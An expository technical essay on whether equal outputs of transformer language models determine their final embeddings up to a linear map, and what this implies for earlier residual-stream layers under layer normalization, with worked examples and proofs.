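# Does the Identifiability of a Transformer's Final Embeddings Constrain Its Earlier Layers?

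## Residual streams, final embeddings and what it means for a representation to be identifiable

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it computes a vector of numbers at each position in each layer, and researchers call these vectors the model's representations of the text. Two transformers with different weights can return the same probabilities for every text. Researchers study whether their representations must then match too using identifiability theory, a part of statistics that has been extended to neural networks. The answer is clear for the last representation before the output. It is much less settled for earlier layers, where it depends a good deal on how a transformer assembles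 that last vector.

### From token to probability

At each position the model starts from a vector h_0 that it looks up for the token there, and a series of blocks then modifies this vector. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions. Feed-forward blocks, which are small two-layer networks, work on one position at a time, and the two kinds alternate. In the usual design, known as pre-norm, block l computes

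h_l = h_(l−1) + F_l(norm(h_(l−1)))

where norm rescales the vector to a fixed size and F_l stands for the attention or feed-forward computation. The vector that F_l produces is the block's *update*. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, give the same formula and note that modern language models predominantly follow it, typically with RMSNorm as the normalization. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates first.

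Every block only adds, so the state after the last block, h_L, is a plain sum: the starting vector plus all the updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. In their vocabulary a block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and "writes" to it by addition. One can cut the sum at any block l and write

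h_L = h_l + R_l

where the remainder R_l collects every update after block l.

The model then normalizes once more, which gives the final embedding f(x) of the text x. Its unembedding matrix holds one vector g(y) for each token y in the vocabulary, and the dot product of f(x) with g(y) is the logit, or raw score, of y. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total. In the notation of Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, the result is

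p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Our example model is small enough to work through by hand. It has two coordinates per vector, one attention block, one feed-forward block, gains all equal to 1, and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. The text is "A B", with starting vectors (7, 1) and (1, 1), and we follow the second position.

1. The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5, so normalization turns it into (1.4, 0.2). It leaves (1, 1) unchanged. Suppose the attention block weights both positions equally. It averages the two normalized vectors to (1.2, 0.6), and its output matrix puts five times the first coordinate into the second. The update is (0, 6), and h_1 = (1, 7).
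2. The feed-forward block normalizes (1, 7) to (0.2, 1.4). Its single hidden neuron computes five times the second coordinate minus five times the first, which comes to 6 (a negative result would count as zero), and writes that amount along the direction (1, −1). The update is (6, −6), and h_2 = (7, 1).
3. The final normalization gives f(x) = (1.4, 0.2). With g(A) = (1, 0), g(B) = (0, 1) and g(C) = (−1, −1), the logits are 1.4, 0.2 and −1.6. The probabilities are about 74%, 22% and 4%.

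If h_2 had been (14, 2), the probabilities would have been the same, because the final normalization removes the vector's length. The result also depended on the first token. If the starting vector at that position had been (1, 1) as well, the attention update at the second position would have been (0, 5). Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that an attention head takes in the states at the current and all preceding positions. The state h_l at one position therefore does not determine the output there, because the later blocks also use the states at the positions before it.

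Some recent large models use other residual designs; Wang and colleagues name Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream several times the usual width, in which a mixing matrix multiplies the old state before the block adds its update. In such a model, h_L is not h_l plus a sum of updates, so any argument that assumes plain addition would need reworking.

### Uniqueness up to a class of maps

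In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if knowing the exact distribution of the data would determine its value. A neural network's weights are not identifiable in this sense, because reordering the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Theorists therefore use a weaker notion, defined relative to a class of maps. A representation is identifiable up to that class if, for any two models with the same outputs, some map in the class turns one model's representation into the other's, so the strength of the claim depends on the class.

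A permutation reorders coordinates. In the plane, the only nontrivial permutation swaps the two coordinates, so it sends the point P = (5, 0) to Q = (0, 5) and Q to P. Each coordinate keeps its meaning, and only its index changes.

Rotations, usually grouped with reflections as orthogonal maps, are looser. The rotation that sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b) takes P to (3, 4) and Q to (−4, 3). Individual coordinates lose their meaning, but all lengths, distances and angles stay the same.

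An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear. The map from (a, b) to (a + b, b) leaves P in place and moves Q to (5, 5), which shortens the distance between them from about 7.1 to 5. Straight lines stay straight, and the midpoint of P and Q still maps to the midpoint of their images.

Even that can fail under an arbitrary invertible map. The map from (a, b) to (a, b + a²/5) moves P to (5, 5) and leaves Q in place, but it moves the old midpoint (2.5, 2.5) to (2.5, 3.75), which is off the line between the new P and Q. The class allows this map because it requires only invertibility, and subtracting a²/5 from the second coordinate undoes the map. Identifiability up to an arbitrary invertible map is therefore very weak. It means only that whenever one model gives two texts the same vector, the other model does too.

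Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, arrange network symmetries in a similar hierarchy and locate each in the transformer. Hidden neurons with the common GELU nonlinearity allow only permutations. Inside an attention head, only certain products of weight matrices affect the result, so one can multiply one factor by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. The residual stream allows rotations. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends only on a vector's length, so after folding the gains into the neighbouring matrices, one can rotate everything that blocks write to the stream and undo the rotation wherever they read from it without changing the outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the stream having no "privileged basis". Because the rotated model has exactly the same outputs, no theorem about outputs can determine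 the stream's states more precisely than up to a rotation.

Two models with equal output distributions can have different final embeddings, but under a mild condition on how widely the embeddings and unembeddings spread, a single invertible matrix maps one model's final embeddings to the other's. This property is called *linear identifiability*.

Exact agreement is a demanding requirement for real networks, so *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) allows a tolerance. Representations f and f′ from any two models that reach the lowest possible expected loss are near-identifiable up to a class of maps if some map T in the class keeps the distance between f(x) and T(f′(x)) below a bound ε for essentially every input x. Setting ε to zero recovers the exact notion. This definition starts from models that minimize the training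 loss, while Nielsen and colleagues start from models with equal output distributions. The two coincide for language models only if training reaches its optimum on unlimited data and the architecture is rich enough to represent the true distribution.

Nelson and colleagues also separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if training again from a different random seed produces the same representation, up to a simple map. It is *structurally* identifiable if it matches some hidden quantity that generated the data. In one of their examples, pictures of a white square differ in the square's horizontal position and size. A network recovers this structure if its representation yields position and size themselves, up to something like reordering and sign. Two networks could agree perfectly with each other without recovering the structure,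 if both mixed position and size into the same pair of coordinates. Structural identifiability is the stronger property and needs assumptions about how the data arose. Whether equal outputs force equal internal representations is a question only about statistical identifiability, so it doesn't require a language model's vectors to correspond to real features of the world.

### Measuring whether two layers agree

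To compare a layer of one model with a layer of another, researchers run both models on the same N inputs, record one vector per input from each, and stack the vectors into two matrices, X and Y. They usually subtract the mean of each column. The common measures differ mainly in which maps between X and Y they do not count as differences. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders the measures that fit a map by how flexible that map is, from matching single neurons through rotations to general linear fits.

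A Procrustes fit looks for the rotation or reflection that brings X as close as possible to Y and reports the distance left over. Linear regression allows any matrix and reports R², the share of variance in one representation that the other predicts. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the two correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) fits no map at all. It computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each model and then compares the two tables of similarities. For centred data its linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose, equals

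‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

To see the differences, let X be a round cloud of points in the plane, with two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. We first compare X with a copy whose second coordinate is multiplied by ten. We then compare X with the same stretched copy after replacing its first coordinate with noise that has the same variance and is unrelated to X.

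| Measure | Stretched copy | Stretched copy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, squared distance at unit size (0 is a perfect match, 2 the worst) | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Regression R², copy from original | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Regression R², original from copy | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The stretched copy is an exact linear image of the original, so it gets a perfect score under regression and CCA. Its CKA score is lower because CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but not to stretching. Destroying half of the shared information then leaves CKA unchanged, because the large coordinate dominates the similarities between points. The regression R² falls in one direction but barely falls in the other, so a single R² can mislead if its direction isn't reported.

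In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) give the general rule that a similarity measure should be invariant to exactly the maps that one treats as leaving a representation the same. For linear identifiability, this favours regression or CCA. A low CKA score between two final embeddings is compatible with the theorem, and even a high score does not confirm a linear match.

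CCA and regression can give misleading scores when there are too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps gives the same score to any two full-rank representations once the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. With 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 texts, a linear fit is perfect whatever the models have learned. Using many more inputs than coordinates and scoring the fit on held-out inputs avoids this problem.

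Kornblith and colleagues also have a deeper objection to such measures. Gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different random starts share their largest directions of variation, so a measure that ignores scale discards meaningful information. This is a good reason to also report Procrustes or CKA when studying what training produces. The objection is weaker when studying what the outputs alone determine, because they do not determine the scale of directions in the final embedding.

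### States, updates and circuits

"The interior of the model" can mean its states, its updates or its circuits, and a constraint on one need not constrain the others. The states are the vectors h_l, and the updates are the differences between successive states. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) treats a circuit as the path through attention heads and feed-forward blocks that computes some behaviour.

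In the small model above, the attention block's update was (0, 6). One head could write all of it, or two heads could write (0, 10) and (0, −4), and the state h_1 would be (1, 7) either way. As Liang and colleagues observe, the sum does not preserve how the components split the total. Two models could therefore have identical states and still use different circuits.

The step from states to updates looks safer, since h_l − h_(l−1) is the update of block l. It is safe if one knows the states exactly, or up to a single matrix that serves for all layers. Suppose instead that the second model's states are A_l h_l, with a separate matrix A_l for each layer. Its update at block l is then

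A_l h_l − A_(l−1) h_(l−1) = A_l (h_l − h_(l−1)) + (A_l − A_(l−1)) h_(l−1)

and the last term has nothing to do with the first model's update. Layer-by-layer linear agreement of states, which is what most comparisons test, does not carry over to updates.

Suppose two transformers have the same output distribution, so that one invertible matrix relates their final embeddings. Must a simple map also relate their states at an earlier block? Klabunde and colleagues warn that neural networks in general can have similar outputs but dissimilar representations. The argument that transformers are different is that each block adds its output to the residual stream, so an earlier state is h_l = h_L − R_l, where h_L is the last state and R_l is the sum of what the later blocks added. If the outputs determine h_L well enough, and R_l is small or itself constrained, then h_l should be partly constrained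 too.

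## What equal outputs fix about the final embedding

The argument about earlier layers starts from the claim that equal outputs determine the final embedding up to one invertible matrix. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Nielsen and colleagues later gave a slightly sharper version. The proof needs only a few lines of linear algebra, which show exactly which facts about a model the theorem uses.

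### The theorem and its proof

Let M be the number of coordinates in the final embedding f(x) and in each unembedding g(y). Adding one fixed vector to every g(y) changes all the logits of a text by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, so only differences between unembeddings affect the output. Nielsen and colleagues therefore pick a reference token y_0 and work with g_0(y) = g(y) − g(y_0). They also pick a reference text x_0 and define f_0(x) = f(x) − f(x_0).

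A model satisfies the *diversity condition* if M texts have linearly independent vectors f_0(x) and M tokens have linearly independent vectors g_0(y). This rules out models whose embeddings or unembeddings all lie in a flat subset with fewer than M dimensions.

Suppose that (f, g) satisfies this condition, that a second model (f′, g′) has the same width M, and that both models give p(y | x) the same value for every text x and token y. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that

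f(x) = A f′(x) and g_0(y) = A^(−T) g_0′(y)

for every text and every token, where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of A. The proof has six steps.

1. Divide p(y | x) by p(y_0 | x). The sum in the softmax cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves log p(y | x) − log p(y_0 | x) = f(x)·g_0(y).
2. The two models have equal probabilities, so these log-ratios are equal too: f(x)·g_0(y) = f′(x)·g_0′(y).
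3. Choose M tokens whose vectors g_0(y) are linearly independent and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. Build L′ from the second model's vectors for the same tokens. The M equations from step 2 become L^T f(x) = L′^T f′(x).
4. L is invertible, so f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L^(−T) L′^T. Neither L nor L′ depends on the text, and one matrix therefore serves for all texts.
5. Choose M texts whose vectors f_0(x) are linearly independent, make them the columns of N, and build N′ from the second model. Step 4 gives N = A N′. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and N has rank M, so A and N′ have rank M as well. Hence A is invertible.
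6. Put f(x) = A f′(x) into step 2. This gives f′(x)·(A^T g_0(y) − g_0′(y)) = 0 for every text. By step 5 the vectors f′(x) span the whole space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. So A^T g_0(y) = g_0′(y), which is the second half of the theorem.

The original version by Roeder and colleagues assumes diverse unembeddings in both models and allows separate matrices for the embeddings and unembeddings. The version above assumes diversity in only one model and ties the two matrices together.

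No stronger conclusion is possible without further assumptions, because for any model and any invertible matrix A, replacing f by A f and g by A^(−T) g leaves every dot product, and therefore every probability, unchanged.

The theorem also implies that if two models have equal outputs, linear probes can recover the same information from their final embeddings. Linear probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's vectors to test whether the vectors encode some property. A probe with weights w on f(x) gives the same scores as a probe with weights A^T w on f′(x).

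### An example with three tokens

We reuse the earlier three-token model, but call its tokens red, green and blue to avoid confusion with the matrix A. Their unembeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The text in that example had the final embedding (1.4, 0.2). A second text has the final embedding (−0.2, 1.4), which gives the three tokens probabilities of about 16%, 78% and 6%.

With blue as the reference token, g_0(red) = (2, 1) and g_0(green) = (1, 2). The log-ratios are 3.0 and 1.8 for the first text, and 1.0 and 2.6 for the second. Anyone can compute these four log-ratios from the model's output probabilities alone.

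Now suppose that a second model has the same probabilities but the unembeddings (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for green and (0, 0) for blue. Its matrix L′ is the identity, so its final embeddings have to equal the log-ratios themselves: (3.0, 1.8) and (1.0, 2.6). The matrix that takes them back to the first model is

A = ⅓ × [2, −1; −1, 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. It sends (3.0, 1.8) to (1.4, 0.2) and (1.0, 2.6) to (−0.2, 1.4), as the theorem requires.

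The two texts' embeddings are perpendicular in the first model and about 38 degrees apart in the second. The outputs therefore do not determine the cosine similarity between final embeddings, a common way to judge whether a model treats two texts alike.

The second model has no freedom in where it places a fourth token. If the first model gives grey the unembedding (1, 1), then g_0(grey) = (2, 2), and the second model must place grey at A^T (2, 2) = (⅔, ⅔) relative to blue. In a large vocabulary, M + 1 suitable tokens determine the matrix, which then fixes the positions of all the others.

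Removing a token shows why the diversity condition is needed. With only red and blue, the single log-ratio 3.0 requires the first text's embedding (a, b) to satisfy 2a + b = 3. The vectors (1.4, 0.2), (1, 1) and (0, 3) all qualify. In a second model with the same outputs, each text's embedding could lie anywhere on its line, so a single matrix need not relate the two sets of embeddings.

### What the theorem assumes

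Diversity of the unembeddings requires at least M + 1 tokens. Language models easily meet this requirement. Nielsen and colleagues note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width at most in the thousands. Having enough tokens doesn't guarantee that their vectors span the space, but Roeder and colleagues point out that randomly initialized vectors do so with probability one. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates cannot satisfy the diversity condition.

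The theorem also requires both models to have the same width, as the rank argument in step 5 shows. Consider a table of the log-ratios f(x)·g_0(y), with one row per text and one column per token. If a model of width M satisfies the diversity condition, its table has rank exactly M. A narrower model cannot produce that table, and a wider one can do so only if its embeddings or its unembeddings fail to span its own larger space. *All or None* (2024), by Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, covers such cases by dropping the diversity condition and proving a weaker, "extended-linear" relation. As Nelson and colleagues summarize it, the linear match then holds on a subspace of the representation space. Equal outputs do not determine the part of a wide model's representations that lies outside that subspace.

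Exact equality of outputs is the most demanding premise. Ideal training would produce it given unlimited data and a rich enough architecture, but Nelson and colleagues also require every token to have a positive probability after every text. If some token never follows a given text, lowering its logit further always reduces the loss, so no optimum exists.

Nielsen and colleagues treat f and g as arbitrary functions of the kind that sufficiently large networks can compute. The theorem therefore covers transformers, recurrent networks and, in principle, a lookup table, and it applies even when one network has two blocks and the other has two hundred. But the proof doesn't depend on how a network computes f, so it doesn't use the layers, residual stream or attention. It doesn't even use the final normalization, which limits the vectors that f(x) can be. The theorem shows that two functions from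 texts to vectors agree up to a matrix, and two networks can still compute the same function in very different ways. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem that any extension of their work would first have to solve.

### Models that almost agree

Independently trained models practically never have equal outputs, so the theorem matters in practice only if some version of it survives small differences. The usual measure of such differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one text it is

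Σ_y p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

and one then averages over texts. If the first model had generated the training data, this average would be exactly the amount by which the second model's expected loss exceeds the first's. KL divergence is in this sense the quantity that ordinary training pushes down.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have a small KL divergence without having similar embeddings. Their construction uses two dimensions and four tokens, named here after compass directions. In the first model, the unembeddings are (ρ, 0) for east, (0, ρ) for north, (−ρ, 0) for west and (0, −ρ) for south. There is one text for each token, and its embedding has length 1 and points in the direction of that token's unembedding, which makes that token the most likely. The second model swaps the unembeddings of west and south and also swaps the embeddings of their texts,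 so every embedding still points toward its own token.

No matrix maps one set of embeddings to the other. The east and north texts stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the matrix would have to be the identity, but the west text moves from (−1, 0) to (0, −1).

The outputs differ after the west text, where the first model gives east the lowest probability and the second gives north the lowest. As ρ grows, though, both models put nearly all their probability on west, so the differences between their probabilities for the other tokens shrink.

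| Unembedding length ρ | Probability of the top token | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.129 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.00007 | 0.50 |

The embeddings do not depend on ρ, so the mismatch between them does not shrink as ρ grows. Nielsen and colleagues simulated model pairs of this kind and found that the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 between ρ = 3 and ρ = 18, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

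This construction needs a model that is almost certain of the next token after every text, which is somewhat unrealistic because real text often leaves several continuations open. However, the mechanism does not depend on complete certainty. Recovering f(x) in step 3 takes M log-ratios, which means hundreds or thousands of tokens, and after most texts only a few tokens have appreciable probability. Nearly all the log-ratios that determine the embedding therefore involve tokens that contribute very little to the KL divergence.

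A similar rearrangement can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class formed a cluster, and the truck cluster lay between automobile and ship in one training run but between automobile and horse in another. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, yet their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equal loss is a much weaker condition than equal outputs. The pair does not illustrate the theorem about small KL divergence, because the divergence between the models was large, at 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes, and a wider embedding might not force clusters into competing orders.

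### Logit distance and the directions that the output barely uses

The counterexample works because KL divergence weights each token by its probability. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) respond with a distance that weights all tokens equally. For each text, they shift each model's logits to sum to zero. The logit distance d_logit is the root mean square, over texts, of the length of the difference between the two models' shifted logit vectors. In the compass example, d_logit equals √2 ρ and grows from 4.2 to 17.0 over the rows of the table, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

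To measure the mismatch between representations, they go back to the matrix in step 4. When the outputs are equal, every suitable choice of tokens yields the same A. Otherwise different choices yield different matrices. The dissimilarity d_rep is the root mean square of the gap between f(x) and A f′(x) over all texts and all choices of tokens. Provided that every choice gives an invertible L, they prove that

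d_rep ≤ √(2M/(k − 1)) × d_logit / σ_min

where k is the number of tokens and σ_min is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices L. The smallest singular value of a matrix is the least factor by which it stretches any vector.

Dividing by σ_min accounts for the fact that outputs constrain the embedding less in directions that affect them less. Suppose two tokens have g_0 equal to (2, 0) and (0, 0.01). Moving f(x) by 1 along the first coordinate changes one log-ratio by 2, while moving it by 1 along the second changes the other by only 0.01. If two models with these unembeddings agree on both log-ratios to within 0.01, their embeddings agree to within 0.005 in the first coordinate but can still differ by 1 in the second. If the output doesn't depend on a direction at all, the diversity condition fails and equal outputs don't constrain the embedding in that direction.

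The compass example is consistent with the bound for the same reason. Longer unembeddings increase σ_min in the same proportion as the logit distance, so the bound stays at about 1.9 for every ρ. The actual dissimilarity stays at about 1.2, which is large for embeddings of length 1.

For a real vocabulary, the bound is probably loose. Because σ_min is the worst case over all choices of tokens, a single pair of tokens with nearly identical unembeddings is enough to make it tiny. A companion result in the same paper avoids this particular problem. It guarantees a mean canonical correlation of at least

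1 − d_logit² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. This depends on how much the logits really vary across texts, and rescaling the embeddings does not change it. Weak directions are still the limiting factor.

KL divergence does bound d_logit if tiny probabilities are ruled out. Nielsen and colleagues show that if both models give every token at least probability τ after every text, with τ below one third, then d_logit² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a hundred million, the factor is about 136 billion. They also show that, apart from logarithmic terms, no better dependence on τ is possible, so for language models a small gap in loss gives no useful guarantee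 about the final embedding.

Their experiments suggest that the choice between the two distances matters in training. They trained student networks to imitate a teacher, using either KL divergence or logit differences as the loss. One dataset, SUB, contains bird images from 33 classes, with each image annotated with an attribute such as crest colour. The teachers encoded both the class and the attribute. Students trained with KL divergence identified the class 93% of the time, slightly more often than their teachers. But a linear probe on their embeddings recovered the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers and 3% for guessing. Students trained on absolute logit differences reached 92% on the class and 75% on the attribute. Their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.99, compared with 0.42 for the KL students.

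On this dataset, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to their teachers in KL divergence than the students trained to minimize it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect easier optimization rather than information that KL divergence does not capture. Nielsen and colleagues tested only synthetic data and images, and they leave language models, whose vocabularies are large enough to meet their assumptions, to future work.

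### How closely trained models agree

The counterexamples show which solutions are compatible with the outputs, but not how often trained models disagree. Training may favour some of these solutions over others. When Roeder and colleagues trained two small networks on an 18-class problem that the architecture could represent exactly, the mean canonical correlation between their two-dimensional embeddings reached its maximum after about 4,000 steps. In a harder task, where networks had to match the top and bottom patches of photographs, linear similarity increased with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. Nielsen and colleagues likewise found in synthetic tasks that wider networks learned more similar outputs and embeddings, with less variation between seeds.

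Nelson and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia-160M, an openly available language model, trained from different random seeds. They fitted increasingly flexible maps from one copy's vectors to the other's and measured the average distance that remained. They divided this distance by the representation's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of its vectors.

| Map between the two seeds | Remaining error, as a share of the diameter |
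|---|---|
| Reordering of coordinates, with sign changes | 0.219 |
| Procrustes fit, with one overall scale factor | 0.150 |
| Any linear map | 0.131 |

Allowing a rotation instead of a reordering removes almost a third of the error, and allowing an arbitrary matrix removes only a further eighth. The theorem allows any amount of stretching between the two models' embeddings, so they agree in shape more than equal outputs would require. This fits the suggestion by Kornblith and colleagues that training favours certain scales.

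An error of 0.131 is hard to judge, although Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of such models excellent. The diameter depends on the two most distant vectors, so a few outliers would make any error look small. Their table gives no baseline, such as the error from always predicting the mean. Two pairs of masked autoencoders, networks that learn to fill in missing parts of images, had errors of 0.036 and 0.048 under a linear map, considerably better than Pythia. The fit also used no held-out data, which tends to favor the most flexible map.

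If the outputs were exactly equal and the model were diverse, the error under a linear map would be zero. The remaining 0.131 could come from real differences between the two seeds' predictions, or from directions that the unembedding barely uses, where a tiny difference in the logits allows a large difference in the vectors. Measuring the logit distance between the seeds would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include it.

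How far the theorem applies also depends on which vectors they compared. The appendix describes them as "penultimate-layer hidden states" and does not specify whether they come from before or after the final normalization. Elsewhere in the paper, the penultimate layer is the representation that a linear map turns into logits. If the appendix uses the term in the same way, the vectors are f(x), and the theorem applies to them directly. If they are instead the last residual stream states, h_L, they also carry the length that the normalization removes, and the theorem does not cover that length.

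## What layer normalization hides and what it fixes

The linear match holds for the final embedding f(x), which the model computes by normalizing the last state of the residual stream, h_L(x). This normalization discards some information, because different states can have the same normalized vector. It also gives all the resulting vectors the same length, a constraint that the identifiability proof did not use.

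### The lost length

Let G be the diagonal matrix of gains and n(x) the normalized state before the gains. With RMSNorm,

n(x) = h_L(x) / rms(h_L(x)) and f(x) = G n(x)

where rms is the root mean square of the coordinates. Multiplying h_L(x) by any positive number leaves n(x) unchanged, so the outputs carry no information about the length of the last state.

The lost scale can differ from text to text. For example, the two-coordinate model from before, with gains of 1, might give three texts the last states (7, 1), (−1, 7) and (1, 1). A second model could be the same except for one more feed-forward block at the end, which adds five times the normalized state it reads.

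| Last state, first model | Update of the extra block | Last state, second model | Final embedding in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | (7, 1) | (14, 2) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| (−1, 7) | (−1, 7) | (−2, 14) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (6, 6) | (1, 1) |

The two models have identical logits for every text, but no matrix turns the first model's last states into the second's. To match the first two rows, a matrix would have to double every vector, but the third state is six times as large in the second model. Linear identifiability therefore fails just before the final normalization, although the directions of the states still agree in this example.

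LayerNorm also removes the mean of the coordinates. For example, the state (12, 14, 22) is twice the state (1, 2, 6) plus 10 in every coordinate. Subtracting the means leaves (−4, −2, 6) and (−2, −1, 3), which become the same vector after rescaling. The output of LayerNorm therefore leaves two numbers per text undetermined, the mean and the scale of the state.

In practice, normalization leaves a faint trace of the state's original length. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) that implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes normalized vectors slightly too short. If ε is 0.00001 and the state has a root mean square of 5, the shortfall is about two parts in ten million. Finlayson and colleagues plotted the lengths of normalized vectors for two trained models and found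 them bunched near the maximum, more tightly in the larger model. We ignore ε from here on.

The length of any state before the last can affect the model's output, because it determines how much later updates can turn the state. Suppose the attention block in our example had produced the state (2, 14) instead of (1, 7). The feed-forward block would have normalized it to the same vector and added the same update, (6, −6), but the last state would have been (8, 8) instead of (7, 1). Red and green would then be equally likely, whereas the original model gives them 74% and 22%. The mean of a state, by contrast, has no effect at any layer of a pre-norm transformer with LayerNorm, because every block subtracts it first.

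The argument from additive layers recovers an earlier state by subtracting the later updates from h_L. This subtraction requires both the direction and the length of h_L, but the outputs determine at most its direction.

### From an arbitrary matrix to a rotation

RMSNorm also constrains the final embeddings. It gives every n(x) length √M, so the normalized states of all texts lie on a single sphere. If two models have equal outputs, the matrix that maps one model's final embeddings to the other's must be compatible with both models' spheres, which rules out most matrices.

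The derivation below is ours, but it uses known geometry. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used the sphere to recover a model's output matrix from its logits, up to a rotation or reflection. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) restated that method and gave the conditions under which it works. Both papers analyse a single model that an outsider wants to copy, whereas we compare two models under the assumptions of the linear identifiability theorem, with RMSNorm, nonzero gains and no bias.

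1. The theorem gives f(x) = A f′(x), which means G n(x) = A G′ n′(x).
2. Let B = G^(−1) A G′. Then n(x) = B n′(x) for every text.
3. Both vectors have length √M, so n′(x)^T (B^T B − I) n′(x) = 0 for every text.
4. This is a quadratic equation in the coordinates of n′(x). Suppose that the normalized states satisfy no equation of this form except the trivial one, whose coefficients are all zero. Then B^T B = I, so B is an orthogonal matrix, which we call Q.
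5. Solving for A gives A = G Q G′^(−1).

Step 4 assumes that the states lie on no quadric centred at the origin other than the sphere. A quadric is a surface defined by a quadratic equation, such as an ellipsoid. If the states lay on both the sphere and such an ellipsoid, a map that stretches the ellipsoid into the sphere could also satisfy step 3.

Step 4 gives n(x) = Q n′(x), and restoring the lost lengths gives

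h_L(x) = s(x) Q h_L′(x)

with a positive number s(x) that depends on the text. One rotation or reflection relates the directions of the last states, so the angle between the last states of any two texts is the same in both models. This is more than the theorem gives for final embeddings, whose angles can differ because each model has its own gains.

The two models that illustrated the theorem give an example of what this rules out. The first had the embeddings (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4) for two texts, and the second had (3.0, 1.8) and (1.0, 2.6). If these are the only two texts, the second model could be an RMSNorm transformer, because dividing its coordinates by gains of about 2.86 and 1.90 gives both vectors the required squared length of 2. Suppose a third text has the embedding (1, 1) in the first model. For the outputs to be equal, its embedding in the second model must be (3, 3). Dividing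 that by the same gains gives a vector with squared length 3.6, and no other gains work for the first two texts. So no two-coordinate transformer with RMSNorm and no bias can have the second model's three embeddings, although abstract functions can.

Two texts were too few because a quadratic equation of this kind in two coordinates has three coefficients. In M coordinates, the equation has M(M + 1)/2 coefficients, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. There are enough texts, since the theorem assumes equal outputs on all of them and two-token texts alone number in the billions, but it is still an open question whether their normalized states are varied enough.

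For small models, the outputs seem to determine a unique ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid to the outputs of a language model with a million parameters and 64 coordinates, then compared it with the model's actual weights. The two matched closely, apart from a slight underestimate that they attribute to ε. The fit would not have recovered the right ellipsoid if the outputs had also lain on another quadric. Carlini and colleagues report that their version works on Pythia-14M. Nobody can run this check on a large model, because the time needed grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters.

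According to Khilar, a simpler test by Carlini and colleagues, which counts the dimensions the logits occupy, found 757 dimensions for GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768. LayerNorm can account for at most one of the eleven missing dimensions. If a model barely uses some directions, neither the linear match nor the rotation is well determined along them.

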